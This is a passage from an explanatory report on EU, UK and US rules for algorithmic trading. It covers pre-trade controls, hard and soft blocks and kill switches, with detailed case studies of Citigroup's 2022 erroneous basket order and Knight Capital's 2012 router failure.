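Machine learning makes drift more likely because retraining can change a model's behaviour without anyone rewriting a rule. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with AI, so ESMA relied on two existing duties. The first is the annual self-assessment, where ESMA wants national authorities to check how firms consider AI. The second is that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. From this, ESMA concluded that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

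That conclusion goes well beyond the rule. A compliance officer can understand in general what data a neural network uses, what it produces and how it has performed in tests, without being able to explain why it sold a particular fund on a particular morning. Most firms can provide a general explanation if that is all ESMA means, but many machine-learning systems would have difficulty qualifying if it means an explanation of individual trades. The briefing is not binding, so national supervisors will have to decide case by case.

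ESMA also noted that some market participants use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that a traditional algorithm turns into orders, often with no human involved. It wants firms to consider the range of signals the AI might produce when they design their pre-trade controls. A traditional algorithm that has passed all its tests can still send bad orders if the AI gives it a signal nobody anticipated.

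The EU's AI Act currently adds little to the rules on algorithmic trading. Its strictest obligations, short of a ban, apply to uses it classes as high-risk, and AI-based algorithmic trading is not on that list, which is subject to annual review. According to ESMA, a trading system may still have transparency duties if it is meant to interact directly with people. An AI agent that discusses a saver's account and then trades in it might therefore have to disclose that it is an AI, while its trading would remain subject mainly to MiFID II and RTS 6.

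### The United States

American law has no general definition of algorithmic trading that brings duties like those in RTS 6. FINRA defines an algorithmic trading strategy for a narrower purpose, to decide which of its members' staff must register as securities traders. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* defines it as an automated system that generates or routes orders or order-related messages, but excludes systems that only route complete orders to a market.

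Since 30 January 2017, FINRA has required people to pass an exam and register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares and certain related securities, or if they supervise this work from day to day. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016) says the aim is for each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and the code. If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that builds it, both must register, but a junior developer on the team normally does not have to.

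American and European regulators draw similar lines in simple cases. FINRA's definition of an algorithmic trading strategy excludes a service that only builds portfolio recommendations but includes one that can also generate the orders. It also covers programs that slice large orders and automated strategies that limit losses.

ESMA's and FINRA's tests may give different results when a program fills in an order for 80 units and waits for the saver to send it. The program meets ESMA's test because it set one of the order's parameters, the quantity. FINRA's test is whether the system generates or routes orders, and one could argue that the saver generated this order by tapping the button. FINRA's examples do not settle the point.

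FINRA generally does not treat a change of data supplier as a significant modification, whereas ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after one. FINRA's rule sets out who must be qualified to make a change, so it covers changes to a strategy's logic. A new data feed does not change that logic but can still cause bad trades, for example if the new supplier reports prices in a different unit.

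The registration requirement also leaves a gap for robo-advisers. FINRA's rules apply to brokers, so a program's developers do not have to register if the firm that owns it is only an investment adviser, even if the program sends a broker thousands of orders a day.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests effective practices for American brokers in five areas: assessing risk across the firm, developing and changing code, testing, monitoring live systems, and communication between compliance staff and developers. FINRA drew most of these practices from its own examinations and investigations, some of which had ended in settlements over weak controls on matters such as wash sales and excessive message traffic. A wash sale here means trading that creates a false appearance of activity without changing who owns the security.

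Many of FINRA's suggestions match duties in RTS 6. FINRA suggests that firms test significant code away from live trading, use testers who are independent of the developers, and keep old versions of the code. It also suggests a plain summary of each strategy, so that compliance staff and regulators can understand its purpose without reading code. It recommends launching with a pilot phase of limited size "where feasible", and expanding only as results are confirmed. Article 8 of RTS 6 requires limits but does not specify what should happen before a firm raises them.

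The European duty is binding but does not include the condition for expansion, which appears only in FINRA's nonbinding guidance in the United States. FINRA cautioned that following the practices in its guidance would not necessarily satisfy a firm's legal obligations. However, the general rules on supervision apply to automated trading, so FINRA's brokers must have appropriate policies for reviewing and testing their algorithms. The SEC's Market Access Rule adds binding controls on orders before they reach a market.

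### The United Kingdom

UK rules remain very close to the EU's. The FCA rulebook chapter *MAR 7A Algorithmic trading* requires firms to have resilient systems with suitable trading limits, to test and monitor them fully, and to prevent erroneous orders. A firm that is a member of a trading venue must tell the FCA immediately if it engages in algorithmic trading. If the FCA asks, the firm must describe its strategies, trading limits and tests within 14 days.

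The chapter refers to RTS 6 for the details. The UK version of this European Commission regulation was still in force in June 2026. The FCA can amend it and has begun to reorganise related rules. In July 2026 it proposed moving the UK version of RTS 7, which covers trading venues, into its own rulebook and revoking RTS 8, which covers agreements with market makers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) lists no proposals for RTS 6. The FCA set a deadline of 16 October for responses and expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

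## Pre-trade controls: the limits an order must pass

Testing and a limited launch reduce faulty orders but cannot prevent them all, and people also mistype orders. Pre-trade controls therefore compare each order with preset limits before it goes to the market, and either block it or warn someone if it exceeds a limit.

### The end of unfiltered access in the United States

Only an exchange's members can send it orders directly. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule* explains that some member brokers used to let customers trade electronically under the broker's market participant identifier, the code that shows which firm an order comes from. The orders could reach the exchange without any check by the broker, a practice known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access. This suited customers who traded at high speed, since every check takes time. But if a customer's program malfunctioned, the broker could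 be responsible for trades it had no chance to refuse.

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains that the rule would effectively eliminate unfiltered access. The rule applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private market that matches orders much as an exchange does, and to brokers that give others that access. If a small broker sends all its orders through a larger one, only the larger one has to comply, so the limits on a saver's orders may be set by a firm the saver has never heard of.

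The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires four kinds of financial check:

- Credit: the broker must reject orders that would take a customer's total above a preset threshold.
- Capital: the same applies to the broker's trading for its own account.
- Price and size: the broker must reject orders outside appropriate limits, judged one by one or over a short period.
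- Duplicates: the broker must reject orders that appear to repeat earlier ones.

Suppose a broker sets a credit threshold of $5 million for the firm behind the saver's program. The program buys $4 million of the bond fund for 500 accounts, and then a fault makes it send all the orders again. The check for duplicates should reject every order in the second batch. If that check fails, the credit check still rejects any order that would take the total above $5 million.

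The broker must also block orders in securities a customer may not trade, let only authorised people use its systems, and make sure surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately.

All of these checks have to work before the order reaches the market. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff rejected "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets a bad order through and then sends a cancellation. The order might trade before the cancellation arrives. The staff also rejected systems that scrambled a bad order so that the exchange could not process it, because a malformed message could cause problems for the exchange.

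The American rule covers orders typed by a trader as well as those generated by a program, so no one has to decide what counts as algorithmic trading, as they do in Europe. A broker may use manual checks only for an order that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades in person.

The broker must keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It can use software from an exchange or a supplier that is independent of the customer, but only the broker may adjust the limits. Otherwise a customer could raise its own limit whenever the limit blocked an order. The broker may delegate some of the regulatory checks, but none of the financial ones, by written contract to a customer that is itself a broker and knows the end customer better. It remains responsible for both kinds.

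Rule 15c3-5 contains no dollar figures. The SEC's staff expect a broker to choose each threshold after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns. They also expect the broker to be able to show how each threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a broker whose faulty software flooded the market with orders in 2012.

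### Five controls in the EU and UK

Article 15 of RTS 6, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, is more specific about what firms engaged in algorithmic trading must check. It requires five controls but lets the firm set the figures. The examples below use invented limits and the saver's program, which is supposed to sell 80 units of a $100 share fund for each account.

- **Price collars** block orders outside a set price range. If the program drops a digit and offers the fund at $10, a 5% collar blocks the order because it is below $95. Article 15 also requires a collar over a period of time. Suppose the program sells in batches, each priced 3% below the last trade. Every batch passes the 5% collar, but the fourth is priced at $88.53. A second collar, set at 10% below the morning's price, blocks it.
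- **Maximum order values** block orders worth too much money. If the program confuses dollars with units and tries to sell 8,000 units instead of $8,000 worth, the order is worth $800,000. A limit of $100,000 blocks it.
- **Maximum order volumes** block orders for too many units. Suppose a faulty data feed reports the fund's price as $1. The program concludes that it must sell 8,000 units to raise $8,000. A value check that uses the same feed also calculates $8,000 and lets the order through, but a limit of 1,000 units blocks it.
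- **Message limits** cap the number of new orders, changes and cancellations. If the program gets stuck and changes the price of one 80-unit order 500 times a second, each version may be correct in price and size. A limit of 100 messages a second stops it after a fifth of a second.
- **Repeated execution throttles** cap the number of times a strategy can run. Suppose the program should sell $4 million of the fund across 500 accounts once, but starts again as soon as it finishes. A throttle set at two runs disables the system after $8 million of sales, when each account has 40 units left.

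The throttle disables the system until a designated employee turns it on again, whereas the other four controls can block one order and let the next through.

Article 15 requires firms to count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. They must also set market and credit risk limits that reflect factors such as their capital, their experience of algorithmic trading and their reliance on suppliers. Firms must automatically block orders from traders who lack permission to trade the product. ESMA expects a firm to use all five controls for each instrument it trades by algorithm, and to justify any omission in its annual self-assessment.

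Exchanges must also have their own price collars and limits on order value and volume under the FCA's *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, part of the UK rules for trading venues. ESMA does not allow investment firms to rely on these alone. An exchange cannot count the orders a firm sends to other exchanges. If a faulty program sells $1 million of a fund on each of five exchanges, only the firm can tell that the total is $5 million.

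Some EU firms give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders through the firm's systems. This is the European counterpart of the arrangement that Rule 15c3-5 covers. The firm must apply its own controls even if the client has some, and only the firm may set or change the firm's controls. Article 15 does not cover firms that neither trade by algorithm nor offer such access, but ESMA still expects them to take steps against erroneous orders.

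### Who can override a limit

A hard block is a pre-trade control that the trader cannot override. A soft block is a warning or temporary stop that the trader can override. In ESMA's reading of RTS 6, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended.

ESMA does not regard a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can release the order, whatever the firm calls it. A trader may not override a hard block, alone or with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Any change to the limit should involve the risk management and compliance functions, whose results do not depend on the trade. Where possible, the firm should write the limit into the algorithm's code so that nobody can enter an order above it.

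ESMA treats slicing a blocked order into smaller ones as an indirect way of overriding the block. Suppose a limit of 1,000 units blocks a trader's order for 8,000. If the trader then sends eight orders for 1,000 units each, all eight pass and the market still receives 8,000 units.

Slicing is also an ordinary way to trade, as with the fund manager whose program sells 8 million units over 400 minutes in pieces of 20,000. ESMA calls the whole order the parent and the pieces its child orders, and expects firms to check at three points:

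- The parent order. If the manager meant to sell 800,000 units and typed one zero too many, each piece grows from 2,000 units to 20,000. A limit of 50,000 units on child orders would not catch the mistake. A limit of 2 million on the parent would.
- Each child order. The parent may be correct while the program slices it wrongly, for example by sending the whole 800,000 units as one piece.
- The sum of the child orders. If the program loses count and keeps selling 2,000 units a minute after the 400 minutes are over, both the parent and every piece still look correct. Only a running total shows that the program has sold more than 800,000.

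Soft blocks should have lower thresholds than hard blocks and should alert both the trader and the staff who monitor trading. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. If several soft blocks trigger together, the monitoring staff should receive an alert and look for unusual activity.

Under Article 15, a firm may submit an order that its own controls have hard-blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. Traders therefore cannot grant the exception themselves, but the firm can still make a legitimate large trade.

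### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) details the best-documented failure of these controls, which happened on 2 May 2022 at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London-based broker.

That morning, during a public holiday in Britain, the firm received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader wanted to offset part of the firm's resulting exposure by selling a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool the desk sometimes used to build such baskets was not working, so the trader entered the order directly in the order management system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the result was a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

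The trader checked the size before continuing. But a data feed was down, and the field the trader looked at used a default price of minus one instead of the real price. It showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 08:56 the system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One of the soft blocks applied to any basket above $100 million. It triggered, but because of the missing data it produced only a message that the system could not find the basket's value.

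Two hard blocks, which the trader could not override, then removed orders above $2 billion and orders above 200 million shares. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | Not stated | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Removed by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
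| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it did not offer all $189 billion at once. While it was selling, four more controls suspended most of the orders. At least 226 of the 242 suspensions came from a limit on the rate of messages. A price control should have suspended a share's orders once the share's price had moved too far, but it stopped only eight.

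At 09:07 the trader checked the desk's risk system, which showed that the desk had oversold European shares by $800 million and that the figure was rising quickly. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries, about 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA stated that the sales "coincided" with the fall, which is weaker than saying they caused it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

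The firm's team that normally monitored the desk's orders was on leave and had handed over six minutes before the error to another desk, which mainly watched clients' orders. That second desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not escalate them. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for an explanation.

#### Refusing and warning

The hard blocks removed $248 billion, or 56% of the basket, without any decision by the trader. The soft blocks produced most of the 711 warnings but removed nothing. The controls detected the problem, since the $100 million soft limit on baskets triggered as designed. Had that limit been a hard block, no sale would have taken place.

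The firm had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. Its $2 billion hard limit applied to each order separately and was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader intended. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a $4 billion hard block on baskets since May 2013. The FCA concluded that a block of this kind would have cancelled the entire basket in London. So would a hard block on any order above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. The London desk had such a block for orders it sent directly to the market, but not for those that passed through its algorithms.

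The price control originally suspended an order when the share's price had moved 5%. The firm raised this limit to 15% in March 2020, when the start of the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it until after the incident more than two years later. According to the FCA, the original limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

Within two weeks the firm had added a $4 billion hard block on baskets and the 95% volume block, returned the price control to 5%, and cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

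Whatever its thresholds, the pop-up was a poor warning because it mixed hard and soft blocks in one list, showed only a fraction of them, and let the trader dismiss the soft ones with one click. ESMA's later recommendation that traders re-enter an order's details might have helped, though a trader who believed that 58 million belonged in the quantity field could have typed it there twice. Requiring the trader to enter the basket's total value in dollars, and comparing that figure with the system's own calculation, would have been a better test for this mistake.

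In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. It took 15% of the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York received the missing block. It reduced the result by 45% for mitigating factors such as the firm's repairs, then by 30% for settling early. One of the breaches concerned the FCA's rule on algorithmic trading systems, although a person had typed the order. The FCA considered that a system that can create orders for an algorithm needs suitable controls of its own.

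The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms, imposed a separate fine of £33,880,000 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The two fines came to about £61.6 million, but not all of that was for one morning's mistake, because the PRA based its case on weak controls in a series of trading incidents (Linklaters, *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*).

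### What supervisors found at other firms

After the crash of May 2022, European regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of investment firms. In January 2024, ESMA launched a joint review, which it calls a common supervisory action, with the national authorities (ESMA, 2024).

ESMA announced the results in July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025). Most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but their implementation and governance of these controls varied and were "not always robust". ESMA repeated this finding in its 2026 briefing as the reason for issuing guidance, including on hard and soft blocks.

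The announcement contained no figures, but the Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) gives a better idea of the problem. The firms generally had the required controls, but at some the compliance function appeared to have no role in them, and at one firm risk management had none either. The trading side handled both the limits and the alerts. It is doubtful that such a firm has hard blocks under ESMA's definition, because no one outside the trading operation has a say in changing them. The findings came from the firms' own replies, so they are better evidence of missing procedures, which a firm has little reason to invent, than of working controls.

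In its 2025 review of ten principal trading firms, the FCA judged that all of them had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Most adjusted the limits to the type of algorithm and the asset. The weaknesses were again in governance. Some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well.

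American examiners have found more basic faults. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 report on oversight of brokers, describes firms that set limits unreasonable for their business or could not show why they had chosen them. Some excluded certain types of order from their price checks. Others let an exchange or a supplier set the limits, although brokers must have direct and exclusive control of them. Some relied on several separate systems and did not consider the total. If a broker applies a customer's $5 million credit limit separately in two systems, the customer's real limit is $10 million.

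FINRA also found brokers that raised a threshold during the day without approval, or failed to restore the earlier value. Citigroup did something similar on a larger scale with its price control. FINRA did not report how many brokers had each fault, so its findings don't show how common each one is.

### The cost of tight limits

Tighter limits stop more faulty orders but also more good ones. Suppose the share fund's price really does fall from $100 to $93 in one morning, and the saver, who needs the money for a house deposit, decides to sell 80 units. A collar set at 5% below the previous day's close blocks the order, as designed. If the broker lifts the collar an hour later, when the price is $88, the delay has cost the saver $400.

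A firm may have good reason to loosen a limit when markets are volatile. Citigroup did so in March 2020 in response to real price movements, and a 5% setting might have suspended many legitimate orders that month. The FCA criticised the firm for never reviewing the new setting once the emergency had passed. ESMA now expects firms to test their controls after a major change in market conditions that could make the controls ineffective. It also considers it good practice to keep checking a recalibrated control after putting it back into use.

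Limits can also block an order that is within the customer's overall limit. The SEC allows a broker to divide a customer's $5 million limit into sub-limits, for example $3 million on one exchange and $2 million on another. This lets the broker enforce the overall limit across separate systems. But a customer who has used the $3 million on the first exchange cannot trade any more there, even if the other $2 million is unused.

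In Europe, both risk management and a designated person must approve an exception for a blocked order, which may take too long for a program that needs to trade within seconds. The American approach is more flexible. The SEC's staff allow a broker to raise a credit or capital threshold after an order has triggered it, provided that the broker considers the circumstances, follows its procedures and records its reasons. This is quicker for a customer who has reached the limit for a good reason, but it also makes it easier for a busy broker to treat the limit as negotiable. FINRA recommends a written process for approving increases and regular checks that any automated system for reversing them works on time.

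Building the controls is expensive. When the SEC adopted its rule, the law firm Cadwalader predicted in *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets* that the controls would be harder and more expensive to implement than the agency had suggested. The expense is a heavier burden for small brokers because they need much the same software as large ones. Small brokers can reduce it by sending their orders through a larger firm.

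People stop reading soft-block warnings that are usually wrong. If a desk sees 200 warnings a week and 199 concern legitimate orders, its traders will learn to click through them. Raising the soft thresholds would reduce false warnings but let more errors through without any warning. FINRA instead recommends that staff who release an order after a soft block record why, and that a supervisor check those reasons separately. A trader who had to justify a $196 billion basket in writing would probably have noticed the mistake.

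None of these drawbacks justified the gap at Citigroup. The $4 billion block that would have prevented the sales was almost 70 times the size of the intended basket, and the basket the trader entered was 111 times the size of the block. An outer limit this loose rejects very few real trades and is mainly meant to catch errors of scale, such as a figure in the wrong field, an extra zero or a faulty price.

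A tight limit also blocks more legitimate orders when a firm's orders vary widely in size. A desk that trades for institutions may sell $1 million of shares in one order and $500 million in the next, so a limit low enough to catch most mistakes would also block many clients' orders. The saver's program trades small amounts in two funds. If its largest legitimate order is $20,000, a hard block at $100,000 would catch the 8,000-unit error without stopping any legitimate orders. A limit in dollars alone would not be enough if the program later added less popular funds. A $100,000 order is insignificant in a fund that trades $200 million a day, but would be half of all trading in one that trades $200,000. FINRA therefore recommends that firms consider how much of a security is available to trade.

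ESMA expects firms to record at least how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they review it. A limit that is too tight is easy to spot because it triggers often and traders complain. A limit that never triggers may be well set or far too loose, and nobody complains about it, so firms hear much more about limits that need loosening than about those that need tightening. Firms can look for loose limits by sending deliberately faulty orders through a test system and checking whether the control blocks them. They can also give every temporary increase an expiry date, so that the old limit returns unless someone makes a case for keeping the new one.

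## Kill switches: who can stop a trading system and what stopping does

Pre-trade controls cannot recall an order that has passed them. To withdraw it, a firm needs a kill switch, which cancels a system's unexecuted orders at once.

### Which orders the switch cancels

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires every investment firm engaged in algorithmic trading to have "kill functionality". In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. This covers orders from its individual traders, trading desks and clients.

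The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. As the European Commission explained, a firm cannot withdraw orders effectively without knowing this. Suppose a firm has 5,000 orders on several exchanges, and a faulty program sent 300 of them. If the firm knows which 300, it can cancel only those. Otherwise it must cancel all 5,000 or let the faulty ones trade while it looks for them. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that most of the ten firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, but some inventories did not specify who had approval to operate each algorithm.

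According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems may use a combination of switches and written procedures as its kill switch, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, immediately. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for trading software, describes a kill switch built to meet the European requirement. The user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the request to only buy orders or only sell orders. The software then asks for confirmation, which takes a moment but reduces the risk of cancelling the wrong orders.

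Cancelling a program's orders does not stop the program. Suppose the saver's program is selling 80 units for each of 500 accounts, 40,000 units in all, and 15,000 have sold when the firm uses the switch. The switch cancels the orders for the other 25,000, but if the program is still running, it may send them again to complete the sale. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system.

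The table compares a kill switch with other ways of stopping trading.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade block | An order that has not reached the market | Orders already on the exchange |
| Kill switch | Unexecuted orders on the exchange | Completed trades, and the program if it is still running |
| Shutting down the algorithm | New orders from the program | Its unexecuted orders and completed trades |
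| Trading halt | Trading by everyone in a security, on one exchange or more | The program and everyone's holdings |
| Closing out | The risk from completed trades | The cost of the extra trades |

Closing out means making the opposite trades, such as buying back the 15,000 units. This requires new orders, so a firm that has disconnected itself from the market cannot close out until it reconnects or finds another broker.

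### Who can use it

RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill switch or to be able to contact, at all times, the people who do. It does not say which employee must hold the switch, so a firm can leave it with its trading or technology staff. Regulators and trading venues must also be able to reach the staff who monitor trading, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

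A firm that gives clients direct electronic access must be able to stop their orders and suspend their access. If a firm uses an outside supplier's algorithm, ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent. Article 12 does not give clients their own kill switch. A saver may be able to end the mandate or close the account, but depends on the firm to withdraw orders in an emergency.

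Trading venues need a switch too, because a firm whose systems have failed may be unable to cancel anything. Under RTS 7, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

- The member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself.
- The venue's order book contains erroneous duplicates.
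- The venue or the regulator has suspended the member.

The venue can suspend a member on its own initiative or when asked by the member, the regulator or a clearing member (a firm that guarantees other firms' trades). The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, can also request a suspension if its rules allow. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), written for a bond trading venue, has separate procedures for requests from customers, the venue itself, the clearing house and regulators. But a venue can cancel only the orders on its own system, so a member's orders on other exchanges remain.

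### Monitoring and smaller responses

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can use the switch. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time whenever they are sending orders. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. Firms must then respond "as soon as possible", but RTS 6 sets no fixed deadline.

Two groups, which ESMA calls lines of defence, must monitor algorithmic trading. The first is the trader in charge of the algorithm, who may know best how it should behave but may also be reluctant to stop a profitable strategy. The second is the risk management function or another independent risk control function, which must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to them. In ESMA's view, the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the powers and procedures to challenge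 them.

The firm must also compare its own records with those of its exchanges and brokers, in real time if they supply the data that quickly. This can reveal trades its own systems missed. The firm must be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time, meaning how much it stands to lose if prices move against it or others fail to pay.

Citigroup's second desk received 284 alerts in May 2022 and escalated none of them, so alerts alone are not enough. ESMA expects firms to write down in advance how staff should respond to different situations, in proportion to the likely disruption. A firm might stop an algorithm for one instrument, market or client, or stop it altogether. It might also cancel its orders, withdraw from the market or use the kill switch.

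Stopping only part of a trading program can be riskier than stopping more of it. Suppose the price feed for the share fund is faulty, so the firm stops the saver's program from trading that fund, but the program keeps buying the bond fund. Across 500 accounts, it could buy $4 million of bonds without the share sales that were supposed to pay for them. Stopping both halves of the trade would be better, even though only one has a fault.

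The UK version of RTS 6 includes Article 12. The FCA's *MAR 7A.3 Requirements for algorithmic trading* requires a firm to have effective business continuity arrangements for any failure of its trading systems.

### The United States and Regulation AT

The SEC's Market Access Rule does not mention a kill switch. In 2015, FINRA suggested a similar mechanism as an effective practice, one that lets a firm quickly disable an algorithm or its supporting platform "with a minimal number of steps". Article 12 instead covers cancelling orders. A firm needs to be able to do both, because disabling an algorithm may leave its orders on the exchange.

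American futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, have a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It proposed rules called Regulation AT in December 2015 and revised them in November 2016. According to the CFTC (2021), the rules would have required some firms that traded by algorithm for their own profit to register. They would also have imposed pre-trade controls, testing and certification on market participants, brokers or exchanges, and set requirements for preserving and giving access to source code.

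Commenters objected that the proposal was too prescriptive, could duplicate existing controls and would cost more than it was worth, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it and 4–1 to propose a shorter set of principles instead, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

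The CFTC adopted the principles on 8 December 2020, again by 4–1, with Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Exchanges had until 12 July 2021 to comply. Under the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange can meet its obligations by adopting rules and risk controls reasonably designed to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. It must also notify CFTC staff of significant disruptions.

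In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) supported the principles as an incremental step and pointed out that they apply directly to exchanges and only indirectly to the firms that trade there. The CFTC had cited existing practices as consistent with its proposal, including a kill switch at the exchange operator CME and automatic cancellation of open orders at ICE Futures US (Morgan Lewis, *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*). The principles therefore encourage kill switches but leave each exchange to decide what its members need. An exchange knows its own systems well, but it has less reason to be strict with firms whose trading earns it fees.

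### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known case of a firm that failed to stop its own program is Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes it in detail.

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into child orders and sent them to the market. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in a program for retail orders that the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch on 1 August 2012. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The new code also reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

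Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Knight was not using Power Peg at the time, so nobody noticed that the counter no longer stopped the orders.

From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody realised that this server lacked the new code and still had Power Peg. A staged launch usually limits the damage from faulty code, but here the fault was on the server that had not received the new code.

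Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. If a customer wanted to buy 80 shares, the server could buy 80 and then keep buying, leaving Knight with the extra shares. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

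At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account also held trades from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

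Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so new orders with the flag switched on the old code, Power Peg, on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, but here that change had kept the old code from running.

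It took about 45 minutes to stop the orders.

| What happened | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that triggered the fault | 212 |
| Trades made | More than 4 million, in 154 stocks |
| Shares traded | More than 397 million |
| Stocks Knight had bought and still held | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Stocks Knight had sold without owning | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |
| Loss | More than $460 million |
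| SEC penalty | $12 million |

Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 75 of the stocks, those trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches, but the SEC treated the lack of such guidance as part of Knight's violation of the rule.

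Cancelling unexecuted orders, which is all that Article 12 requires, would probably have done little, because the router would have sent more. Knight needed to disconnect the router. That would have interrupted service to customers, including those whose orders the other seven servers were handling correctly. The interruption would have been minor compared with losses that averaged about $10 million a minute, but the people deciding did not know that yet.

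### What remains after a stop

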